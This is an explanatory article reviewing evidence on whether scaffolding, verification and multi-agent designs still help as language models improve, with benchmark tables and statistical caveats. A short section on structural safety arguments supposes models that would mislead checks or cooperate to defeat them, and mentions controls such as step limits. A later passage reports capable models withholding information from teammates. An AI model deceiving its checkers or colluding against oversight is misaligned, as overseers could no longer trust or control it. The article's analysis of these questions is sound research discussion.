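# Do gains from scaffolding and verification shrink or grow as AI models improve, and can safety rest on the structure around them?

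## What scaffolds are and how their gain is measured

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it answers one prompt and stops, and it keeps no memory between calls. Developers therefore wrap it in a scaffold, which is ordinary software that feeds the model instructions, runs the commands it outputs, compares several of its answers, or passes its work to another model for checking. A good scaffold can raise a model's test score by tens of percentage points. Researchers disagree about whether this gain will shrink, last, grow, or rise and then fall as models improve. They also disagree about whether a good arrangement of models and checks can keep a system safe regardless of which models it uses.

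The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines scaffolding as additional software "built to help AI models and systems perform certain tasks". Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who studied scaffolds on a public leaderboard of AI agents, include tools, memory, prompts, voting among answers, self-critique and calls to other models. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reserves "scaffolding" for what the model works from (its instructions, tool descriptions and output format) and "harness" for the loop that runs it, but notes that many products use "harness" for both. The two are hard to separate in any case, because the running loop keeps rebuilding the instructions and context, as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out.

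Here, the base model is the language model that a scaffold calls, including any fine-tuning, though some papers use the term only for the model before that extra training. The scaffold is everything around the model that decides when to call it, what input it gets and what happens to its output. A harness is the scaffold of a single agent, consisting of its prompts, tools, memory and control loop.

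### One problem, six scaffolds

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes a problem about a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595 gems. One copy of a model got this right, while another set up the wrong equation, guessed the number of rubies and arrived at 225.

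**Several samples and a vote.** The scaffold puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the output, and returns the most common final answer. If five attempts give 595, 225, 595, 560 and 595, the vote returns 595. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) named this self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* and used 40 samples per question. The idea is that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. If the model makes the same mistake most of the time, the vote returns the wrong answer. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits numbers better than essays.

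In **self-refinement**, the model writes a draft, is asked for feedback on it, and then uses that feedback to rewrite it. In the gems example, useful feedback on the 225 would be that the number of rubies doesn't need to be guessed, because it is 175 − 35. The loop ends when the feedback contains no more corrections or after a set number of rounds, which was at most four in the experiments in *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). The results varied widely by task. With GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while accuracy on maths problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The problem in maths was the feedback step. ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases.

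In **debate among copies**, several copies of a model answer separately, then each reads the others' answers and revises its own. In an example from Du and colleagues, two copies solve a problem about counting gems. One first answers 225 and the other 595, which is correct. In the next round, the first copy accepts that there are 140 rubies but miscounts the emeralds, and changes its answer to 560. A round later, both answer 595. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), a paper on how such debates fail, describes a version that ends with a majority vote on the last round's answers.

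Du and colleagues compared the methods on one ChatGPT-based model, using three copies and two rounds. On six-number arithmetic, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a vote among the copies 69.0%, self-critique 72.1% and debate 81.8%. The order was less clear on grade-school maths, where a single answer scored 77.0%, the vote 81.0%, self-critique 75.0% and debate 85.0%, each with a margin of about four points. In AI safety, "debate" can also mean a different method, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge.

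A **generate-and-check** scaffold samples an answer, passes it to a verifier, and samples again if the verifier rejects it. A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects a proposed answer, such as a model, a test suite, or a proof checker. For the gems, a few lines of code could confirm that there are 35 fewer rubies than diamonds and twice as many emeralds as rubies, and that the total adds up. An early variant, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), used a specially trained model to choose among 100 sampled solutions.

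How much this helps depends on the verifier's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the solver's accuracy without the verifier. If a solver is right 60 times in 100, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, it accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers are then correct, a gain of about 22 percentage points. If the false positive rate rises to 60%, the gain drops to about 9 points, even though the verifier still accepts 90% of right answers. The formula assumes the solver can keep trying until the verifier accepts an answer. When Lu and colleagues tested it, its predictions tracked the measured gains more closely with ten attempts than with three.

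**An orchestrator with sub-agents.** One model splits the task, hands the pieces to other agents and assembles their results. This wastes effort on the gems, because the agent counting emeralds must wait for the agent counting rubies. It works better on tasks that divide into independent pieces. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines a single-agent system as one in which one model instance does all the perceiving, planning and acting in one sequential loop, even if it uses tools or reflects on its own work. The paper sorts multi-agent systems into four kinds: independent (agents work apart and the scaffold combines their outputs), decentralised (agents exchange messages as peers, as in the debate above), centralised (everything passes through an orchestrator) and hybrid. Compared with a single agent, multi-agent systems ranged from 80.8% better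 on financial analysis that split up well to 70.0% worse on step-by-step planning.

Suppose a program that computes the gem count returns 560, but a test expects 595. A coding agent's harness gives the model the task and a list of tools. When the model calls a tool to read the file, the harness adds the file's text to the model's context. When the model proposes an edit, the harness applies it, runs the test and returns the output to the model. This repeats until the test passes or the agent reaches its limit on steps or cost. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) identifies four necessary parts: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools; management of what enters and leaves the model's context; and some control over the run. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds practical matters such as where to store the state of the work and how to recover from failures.

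Harnesses vary widely in size. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code, containing a loop, one command-line tool, a list of messages and two limits. Its makers report coding scores in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, though the scores come from different models and dates. Most of the extra code in the large products handles permissions, recovery, cost control and extensions.

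### What counts as a better model

A model can improve by getting bigger, by receiving more training at the same size, or by being replaced with a later generation that differs in size, data and training all at once. Studies of scaffolds differ in which of these they vary, and results for one kind of improvement do not necessarily hold for another.

Lu and colleagues come closest to separating them. They compare models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters within the same families, and separately compare the Qwen models before and after the training that teaches them to reason at length. That training made the models much better at solving problems, but they gained less from checking their own answers and helped more when checking answers from other model families. Earlier work by Song and colleagues found that the benefit of self-checking grew with the computing power spent on a model's initial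 training. That work used older models without the later training, which may explain the difference. Lu and colleagues suspect that newer models already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If that suspicion is right, training has taught the models to do some of the checking that a scaffold would otherwise provide.

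Comparisons across generations are closer to what a developer faces when a new model comes out, but they are harder to interpret. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed public results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. One scaffold solved 95 more issues than another with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 51 more with Claude 4 Sonnet. The narrowing is statistically solid, but the teams behind the entries chose and tuned scaffold and model together, so the newer model may not be the cause. Kim and colleagues place models from different companies and generations on a single composite index of capability, which obscures which kind of improvement is at work.

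### Three units of gain

The gain from a scaffold is a model's performance with it minus the same model's performance in a stated baseline setup. There are at least three reasonable ways to express this gain, and it can shrink by one measure but not by another.

Suppose a scaffold raises a weak model's accuracy from 40% to 60% and a strong model's from 90% to 95%. In percentage points, the gain is smaller for the strong model, at 5 points rather than 20. As a share of errors removed, the gain is larger for the strong model, whose errors fall by half, from 10 to 5 per hundred, while the weak model's fall by a third, from 60 to 40. The gain is nearly the same for both models when measured by the odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so the scaffold multiplies the weak model's odds by 2.25 (from 40/60 to 60/40) and the strong model's by 2.11 (from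 90/10 to 95/5).

The same thing happens with real data. Wang and colleagues tried self-consistency on two Google models, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and the stronger PaLM with 540 billion. The lower four rows of the table below show the models' accuracies on an easy set of maths problems (MultiArith) and a harder one (GSM8K).

| Case | Without → with scaffold | Points gained | Errors removed | Odds ratio |
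|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented weak model | 40% → 60% | 20 | 33% | 2.25 |
| Invented strong model | 90% → 95% | 5 | 50% | 2.11 |
| MultiArith, LaMDA | 51.8% → 75.7% | 23.9 | 50% | 2.9 |
| MultiArith, PaLM | 94.7% → 99.3% | 4.6 | 87% | 7.9 |
| GSM8K, LaMDA | 17.1% → 27.7% | 10.6 | 13% | 1.9 |
| GSM8K, PaLM | 56.5% → 74.4% | 17.9 | 41% | 2.2 |

On the easy problems in MultiArith, the stronger model gained far fewer points because it had only 5.3 points left to gain. On the harder problems, it gained more by every measure. Someone who looked only at the point gains on MultiArith would have concluded that voting becomes less useful as models improve.

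Which unit to use depends on the purpose. Points suit someone who wants to know how many more tasks will get done, and errors removed suits someone who bears the consequences of every failure. Odds ratios help in comparing models that start from different levels. Gundlach and colleagues plot scores as the logarithm of the odds because a step from 94% to 95% often reflects a bigger improvement than a one-point step in the middle of the scale. But near 100%, small differences in score change the odds ratio a lot. Had PaLM scored 99.0% on MultiArith instead of 99.3%, its odds ratio would have fallen to 5.5. Kim and colleagues report relative change, by which the invented weak model gains 50% and the strong one under 6%.

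The ceiling can also appear on only one half of a benchmark. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested three scaffolds with Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models on questions that require web searches and file reading. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold fell from 25 points with Haiku, the least capable model, to 13 with Sonnet and 3 with Opus, the most capable. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, respectively. These figures exclude runs spoiled by a software fault. One scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain some of the gap.

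Small gains near the ceiling may be noise. *What Broke & Why* (2026) works through a rise from 89.5% to 90.5% on 200 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 3.0, so the one-point rise is only a third of a standard error. If both systems answered the same questions, the right method is a paired test, which requires counting how many answers went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), the best scaffold for the small model GPT-5.4-mini corrected 1,717 wrong answers out of 3,900 items and made 105 right answers wrong, a net gain of 41 points. A scaffold that corrected 200 answers and made 190 wrong on the same items would show a net gain near zero despite changing a tenth of the answers.

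A scaffold's measured gain depends on the baseline as much as on the unit. Gundlach and colleagues compare most scaffolds with a general-purpose scaffold that already has tools, and note that the same scaffolds would look far better against a baseline without tools. Wang and colleagues compare 40 samples with a single answer, which doesn't show how much of the gain comes simply from extra computation.

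### Two senses of "model-agnostic"

Engineers call a scaffold model-agnostic when it runs with more than one model. De Macedo considers this a virtue, since a good harness gets reliable work out of diverse models without depending on any particular one. The evidence that a scaffold is model-agnostic is a list of models someone has tried with it, and that list can be misleading. Liu and colleagues compared two coding scaffolds and found that one did better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other with GPT-4o. On one benchmark, Gundlach and colleagues found that switching scaffolds helped some models and hurt others.

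A structural safety argument holds that a system is safe because of how its parts are arranged, whichever models it uses. This claim covers untested models, including ones that would mislead the checks or cooperate to defeat them, so a record of successful trials cannot establish it alone. de Macedo partly meets this standard by requiring every harness to have at least one control that does not rely on the model's obedience. A step limit in ordinary code qualifies because it ends the run whatever the model writes. A second model that reviews the first one's work is harder to classify because its false positive rate depends on both models. Lu and colleagues found that reviewers accepted more wrong answers from solvers that resembled them.

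The safety question depends on the performance question because a safety argument that relies on models checking models gets weaker if those checks add less with every upgrade. If the checks keep their value, or if their value never depended on a model, the argument may still hold for untested models.

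## The view that gains shrink as models improve

Many engineers who build agents expect most of their scaffolding to stop being useful. In their view, a scaffold makes up for things the model does badly, such as planning, keeping track of its work or noticing mistakes. As training makes the model better at those things, the scaffold helps less, but it still uses extra tokens, adds delay and requires messages between agents.

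The argument goes back to *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which the AI researcher Rich Sutton reviewed 70 years of work in the field. He concluded that general methods that exploit computing power win in the end, by a large margin, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to get better results. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computing power becomes available, and general methods overtake the hand-built ones.

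Lee (2026), in *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, applies Sutton's argument to harnesses. Hand-crafted chess rules lost to AlphaZero and rule-based parsers lost to neural networks, and Lee expects the same for code that controls when a model plans, what it remembers and which agent speaks next. But Sutton's argument arguably favours some scaffolds, such as sampling 40 answers and taking a vote, which uses a lot of computation and very little human knowledge. The argument counts much more clearly against a team of agents with job titles and a fixed order of work.

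### What engineers delete

A weak model needs more help with long tasks than a strong one does. McAteer (2026) points out in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* that an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task only about 36% of the time. If a checker caught and fixed half of the mistakes, success would rise to 60%, a gain of 24 points. If the model improved to 99% per step, the same checker would raise success from 82% to 90%, and at 99.9% it would add one point.

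In this example the checker works as well as before but has fewer mistakes to catch. Lee and McAteer make the stronger claim that models come to do the scaffold's work themselves. If a model already checks its own steps, an outside checker will catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes, and the gain will shrink however it is measured.

Lee's main example is the planner-executor scaffold, a standard design in 2024. One model call wrote a plan, another carried out each step, and a third revised the plan based on the results. By 2026, according to Lee, a single model plans, acts and revises in one run. Memory has also become simpler. Engineers used to build databases that summarised past work and searched it for relevant pieces. Anthropic's harness for long-running agents instead keeps a list of features, a progress file and the code's version history, which a model can read as ordinary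 text.

Lee also retells the engineer Lance Martin's experience with a research agent. In 2024, models could not call tools reliably, so Martin's scaffold split each report into sections and had parallel workers write them. A later version let the agents use tools but kept the parallel writing, and the sections didn't fit together. Martin moved all the writing into one final step and the reports improved. Lee takes the general rule from Hyung Won Chung of Meta, who was talking about model architectures: "add structure for the level of compute you have, then remove it". Lee advises teams to plan for a harness to last about 90 days and to ask how long each part would take to remove.

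Engineers can also make the change deliberately. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) describes "compiling" a team of agents into one agent with a library of skills. That agent has to choose the right skill, but it doesn't have to exchange messages with other agents.

These accounts explain well why a part might become useless, but they are weak evidence of how often that happens. Lee gives no scores from before and after Martin's change. McAteer, who also expects models to absorb the harness, cites a test in which one model scored anywhere from 52.4 to 76.2 depending on its harness. Lee also allows that sub-agents will probably survive where work is truly parallel or needs separate contexts, and that an agent acting on real systems still needs narrow permissions, an audit log and a kill switch.

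### Teams of agents across model generations

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, tested the claim by rerunning three multi-agent scaffolds with a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The scaffolds' makers had reported large gains with ChatGPT. Two of the scaffolds, MetaGPT and self-collaboration, divide programming among agents with different roles. In the third, copies of a model debate each other. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming problems. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores.

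| Scaffold and benchmark | Model | One agent → team | Points gained | Errors removed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, HumanEval | ChatGPT | 67.0% → 87.7% | 20.7 | 63% | 3.5 |
| MetaGPT, HumanEval | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.2% → 93.2% | 3.0 | 31% | 1.5 |
| Self-collaboration, MBPP | ChatGPT | 52.2% → 68.2% | 16.0 | 33% | 2.0 |
| Self-collaboration, MBPP | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.6% → 80.8% | 1.2 | 6% | 1.1 |
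| Debate, GSM8K | ChatGPT | 77.0% → 85.0% | 8.0 | 35% | 1.7 |
| Debate, GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.8% → 94.6% | 0.8 | 13% | 1.2 |

The gain shrank in all three units, so a lack of room near 100% can't be the whole explanation. But the ChatGPT figures come from the scaffolds' original papers, and Gao and colleagues could not always reproduce them, which is why they rewrote the self-collaboration prompts. When they ran debate on GSM8K with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from the ChatGPT era, one agent solved 390 of 500 problems and the debating copies solved 392. Across the six models they tried on that benchmark, debate changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.8 points, with no downward trend. Much of the apparent decline on GSM8K may therefore come from different teams having run the tests.

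Their appendix has better evidence. They ran self-collaboration themselves with six models on DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science programming problems.

| Model | One agent | Team | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 25.3% | +11.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 25.0% | 47.7% | +22.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 26.1% | 35.6% | +9.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.2% | 44.9% | +11.7 |
| GPT-4o | 50.4% | 47.3% | −3.1 |
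| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.9% | 62.3% | −0.6 |

The four models that did worst alone all gained about ten points or more, and the two that did best gained nothing, even though they still failed on over a third of the problems. The view predicts this pattern, but other benchmarks in the same appendix don't fit it as well. On BigCodeBench, another programming set, working as a team lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score by 11.3 points and the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash's by only 1.4. On the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, debate added 5.0 points with Gemini 1.5 Flash, 13.3 with 2.0 Flash and 3.3 with 2.5 Pro. The share of AIME errors that debate removed grew with each model, from 6% to 18% to 29%, although the last figure represents two of the seven problems that 2.5 Pro got wrong alone, out of 60.

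Gao and colleagues give three reasons why a team of agents may not beat one agent. The hardest part of a task usually falls to a single agent, and if the model can't do that part, the other agents can't help. An agent can also receive too much input, as when a reviewer lists so many unlikely edge cases that the programmer breaks working code. Finally, information can get lost when it is passed between agents. In one competition problem, an agent found the correct answer, 55, but a summary included only the fact that the solvers disagreed, and the agent settled on 28 in the next round.

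On GSM8K, a team using debate read about 35 times as many tokens as a single agent and wrote about 13 times as many. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on DS-1000, however, the team solved 83 problems that the single agent missed and missed 89 that the single agent solved. Trying one agent first and calling the team only after a failure raised the score to 71.2%, about eight points above either alone. This method used the benchmark's own tests to detect failures. Outside a benchmark, a developer would need a reliable verifier.

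### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues ran a much larger and better controlled test. It appeared as a preprint in December 2025, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2026 under the title *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each as a single agent and in the four kinds of team described earlier, and kept prompts, tools and computing budgets the same across arrangements. The six benchmarks involve web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software issues and command-line tasks. Anthropic retired one model before they ran the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations.

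Teams changed performance by −0.3% on average, but results varied widely, as mentioned earlier. The 80.8% gain in financial analysis came from a centralised team, which raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. Its agents could study news, company filings and operations separately before the orchestrator combined their findings. The 70.0% loss came from independent agents in Minecraft planning, where success fell from 56.8% to 17.0%. A single agent can make a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks and crafting. The teams assigned separate agents to research the recipe and to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and used their budget on messages.

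To predict when a team helps, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how various factors contribute to the success rate. Two of its coefficients produce the threshold. The coefficient for the number of agents is 0.040, which is the effect of adding agents when the single-agent baseline is average. The coefficient for the interaction between the number of agents and the baseline is −0.236, which means that the effect falls as the baseline rises. Leaving the formula's other terms aside, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

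0.040 − 0.236 × baseline,

where the baseline is in standard deviations above or below its mean. The expression reaches zero at 0.040 / 0.236, or about 0.17 standard deviations above the mean. Kim and colleagues convert this to a single-agent score of about 45%. Below that score, more agents should help, and above it they should hurt.

The exact threshold is uncertain. The coefficient of 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.074 to 0.155), and across that interval the threshold ranges from 0.31 standard deviations below the mean to 0.66 above it. Because the coefficient is so close to zero, the threshold also falls near the average baseline of the tasks sampled. Single agents in this study averaged 46.6%, and a different mix of tasks could have given a different threshold.

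The interaction itself is also uncertain. It is statistically significant if the 260 results are independent (p = 0.004), but they come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to resemble each other. A cluster-robust correction for this raises p to 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The baseline's own coefficient remains significant after the correction, and Kim and colleagues therefore call saturation their most robust finding. But that coefficient is positive, so it shows that systems do better on tasks where a single agent does well, not that extra agents add less there.

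The whole formula explains about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to (a cross-validated R-squared of 0.373). A simpler formula with only model capability, number of tools and number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination add little.

Kim and colleagues also checked the threshold on the software and command-line benchmarks, where it gave the right prediction for 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark. The published scores give the same count if one compares the single agent with the best of the four teams. But each score comes from only 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 points. In five of the 15 correct cases, the best team and the single agent differed by one task. Noise also favours the threshold, because a single agent that scores high by luck raises the baseline and reduces the team's gain. Kim and colleagues had also already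 used data from both benchmarks in the regression behind the threshold. In the published abstract, they appropriately describe the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

Even as a rule of thumb, the threshold has to be combined with other facts about the task. Single agents scored almost the same in financial analysis (34.9%) and command-line work (34.4%), but using a centralised team raised the financial analysis score by 80.8% and lowered the command-line score by 19.2%. Whether the work splits into independent pieces seems to matter at least as much as the single-agent score.

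The threshold also depends on a model's score on a particular task, and better models don't necessarily score high on the tasks people give them. Kim and colleagues later tested three models that ranked above all those in the original experiment. On web research, the best team raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 48%. The formula had wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three. So as models master any fixed set of tasks, a scaffold may help less on those tasks but remain useful on harder ones.

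### Coordination costs

Agents in a team have to divide the work, explain it to each other and combine the results, and better models don't remove this need. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, a single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. The single agent was about three times as productive per token as the centralised team.

Kim and colleagues also estimate from the agents' logs that teams of agents working independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a central orchestrator that checked the work. These factors measure how much extra work coordination failures caused. A team's final failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. The independent teams were also an unusually weak design, because the scaffold joined their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote. Teams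 with central checking amplified errors less but did no better overall than single agents, succeeding 46.3% of the time against 46.6%.

One result does support the view. Designs that amplify errors more did especially badly where the single-agent baseline was high, and this pattern remained statistically significant after correcting for clustering (p = 0.030).

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* found no link between capability and cooperation across eight models. When told to maximise the group's revenue, OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that struggled with the task, and small rewards for sharing helped those that withheld information. In coding, Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*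 (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. If better models keep needing protocols or rewards to work together, some scaffolding will keep its value.

### Fewer layers between the model and the task

The bitter lesson also applies to the tools that a harness gives a single agent. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of agent on 729 tasks in business software. One chose from a catalogue of ready-made operations, one used a web browser, and one had only a terminal and a file system and wrote its own code to interact with the software. The table gives success rates, with the average cost per task in brackets.

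| Model | Ready-made tools | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% ($0.51) | 72.2% ($3.29) | 72.7% ($0.56) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% ($0.58) | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 38.8% ($0.23) | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% ($0.11) | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) |

The terminal agents beat those with ready-made tools by 35 to 40 points with every model, and roughly matched the browser agents at a much lower cost. Having more tools didn't help. The agents with ready-made tools solved under a fifth of the tasks on the platform with 83 narrow tools, and came closest to the other agents on a platform with seven general ones. When Bechard and colleagues replaced the ready-made tools with a single tool that could send any request to the software, nearly the whole gap closed, which shows that the ready-made tools had been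 limiting what the models could do.

This is good evidence that hand-built structure can hold a model back, but it doesn't show that the structure ever helped. All four models are from 2026, and the gap between the terminal and the catalogue is about the same for each. Two smaller open-weight models also did better with the terminal. If the catalogue helped weaker models and stopped helping as models improved, the smaller models should have done better with it.

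Some added structure helped. When Bechard and colleagues let a terminal agent save notes on what it had learned and reuse them in later tasks, its success rate rose by 1.6 to 5.3 points depending on the platform, and the cost per task fell by 44% on one of them. The agent wrote the notes itself, so they fit the bitter lesson better than a catalogue designed by engineers, but the harness still had to store them and make them available.

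Bechard and colleagues also gave the terminal agent a browser. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, overall success fell from 72.7% to 72.0% while the cost more than tripled. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, success rose from 78.7% to 81.4%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but they suggest that a second tool is worth having only when the model is capable enough to choose the right one for each part of a task. If so, this addition to the harness became useful because the model had improved.

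## The view that gains persist or grow

Other researchers accept that some parts of a scaffold become useless as models improve, but expect the overall gain to last or even grow. Most scaffolds rely on the model to criticise drafts, plan the work and choose tools, so a better model also improves the scaffold. People also give models harder tasks once they master the current ones.

Both points change the results in McAteer's example, where a checker that fixed half of the mistakes in a 20-step task added 24 points at 95% accuracy per step and far fewer at 99%. Someone with the 99% model may well try a 100-step task. The model alone would finish it about 37% of the time, and the same checker would raise that to 61%, which is also a gain of 24 points. If the model has also become a better critic and fixes 80% of the mistakes, success rises to 82%, a gain of 45 points.

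Tasks do get harder. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that researchers often retire a benchmark once models do well on it and replace it with a harder version. Models can improve on a benchmark quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, although a change of harness explains part of the jump.

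Better models can also write better scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, strong models built scaffolds for weaker ones, which partly made up for what the weaker models couldn't do. Gains may also last for a more basic reason. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) considers the possibility that a single model would have to be larger to reproduce a scaffold's work than to carry out each of the scaffold's calls. If so, a scaffold could add something at any model size, however well the model is trained.

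### A pipeline for olympiad proofs

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a generate-and-check scaffold for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition with six problems. Each problem requires a full proof, so taking a vote among final answers wouldn't work. The pipeline has six steps:

1. **Draft.** The model writes a proof. The prompt stresses rigour and tells the model to present partial results if it can't find a complete solution.
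2. **Self-improvement.** The model reviews and reworks its draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro can spend at most 32,768 tokens on reasoning in one call and nearly always used them all on the first draft, so this step gives it a second budget.
3. **Verifier report.** Under a different prompt, the model checks the proof step by step and lists problems without fixing them. It separates critical errors, such as a false statement or a logical fallacy, from gaps in the justification.
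4. **Review of the report.** The model removes complaints that were themselves mistaken. This step is optional.
5. **Correction.** The model revises the proof using the report, and the process returns to step 3.
6. **Acceptance or rejection.** The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times. It rejects a proof that still has critical errors or major gaps after repeated corrections.

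The five passes matter because a verifier can overlook a flaw once and catch it the next time. If it missed a flaw 30% of the time and the checks were independent, it would miss the flaw five times in a row in only 0.2% of cases. But repeating the check won't help if the model cannot detect a certain kind of flaw. Repetition also causes some correct proofs to fail. A verifier that wrongly objected to a sound proof 10% of the time would pass it five times in a row only 59% of the time, so it is useful to filter out mistaken objections. Huang and Yang found that their verifier seldom missed critical errors, but they did not measure its false positive rate.

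They ran the whole procedure several times per problem if necessary. Their baseline results came from MathArena, an independent evaluation in which each model wrote 32 solutions and picked the most promising one for human graders.

| Model | Best of 32 | Pipeline | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 (83.3%) | 61.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 (83.3%) | 51.7 |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 (83.3%) | 45.2 |

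These are large gains over a baseline that was already a scaffold. They also suggest that models had become much better critics. In the 2023 *Self-Refine* experiments, ChatGPT rarely found fault with its own maths answers. By 2025, models could find enough faults in their own olympiad proofs to repair them, though careful prompting also helped.

The table does not show that the gain grows with ability. All three models ended at the same score, so the one with the lowest baseline gained most. With only six problems, even that order could easily change. If GPT-5 had solved the sixth, its gain would have been 61.9 points, the same as Grok-4's. The two score columns also aren't quite comparable. No whole number of problems out of six gives 31.6%, so MathArena must have given partial credit or averaged several attempts. The comparison isn't compute-matched either.

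MathArena later ran the pipeline itself on a 2025 competition for university students, held after Huang and Yang had released their code. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone, which would have ranked 92nd among the 434 human participants, and 94.5% with the pipeline, which would have ranked 3rd. This is stronger evidence that the pipeline works, but it covers only one model.

### Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard

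The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which supplied Gundlach and colleagues' data, also provides a comparison across several models. In its *CORE-Bench Hard* test, an agent receives the code behind a published scientific paper and has to install what the code needs, run it and answer questions about the results. The leaderboard's own scaffold for this test, *CORE-Agent*, works with models from many companies, while *Claude Code* is Anthropic's harness for its own models.

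| Model (2025) | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May) | 28.9% | 46.7% | +17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August) | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) | 37.8% | 62.2% | +24.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November) | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |

Opus 4.1 did worse with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, and there is no good reason to leave it out of the comparison. Without it, Claude Code's advantage doubles from the oldest model to the newest. The advantage also grows when measured as the share of errors removed (25%, 39% and 62%) or as an odds ratio (2.2, 2.7 and 4.8).

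The sample is also small, with 45 tasks and a single run behind each score in the table. If the runs are independent, the growth from 17.8 to 35.6 points is about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The leaderboard also includes runs of CORE-Agent with a larger reasoning budget. Against those runs, Claude Code's advantage is 13.3 points for Sonnet 4, 17.8 for Sonnet 4.5 and still 35.6 for Opus 4.5.

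Automatic grading probably understates the strongest result. The leaderboard's team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand and found that the grader had marked eight correct answers as wrong. After correcting these and dropping one task that nobody could reproduce any more, they raised the score with Claude Code to 95.5%. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, they write that many such errors appear only when agents are good enough to solve a task in an unexpected but valid way.

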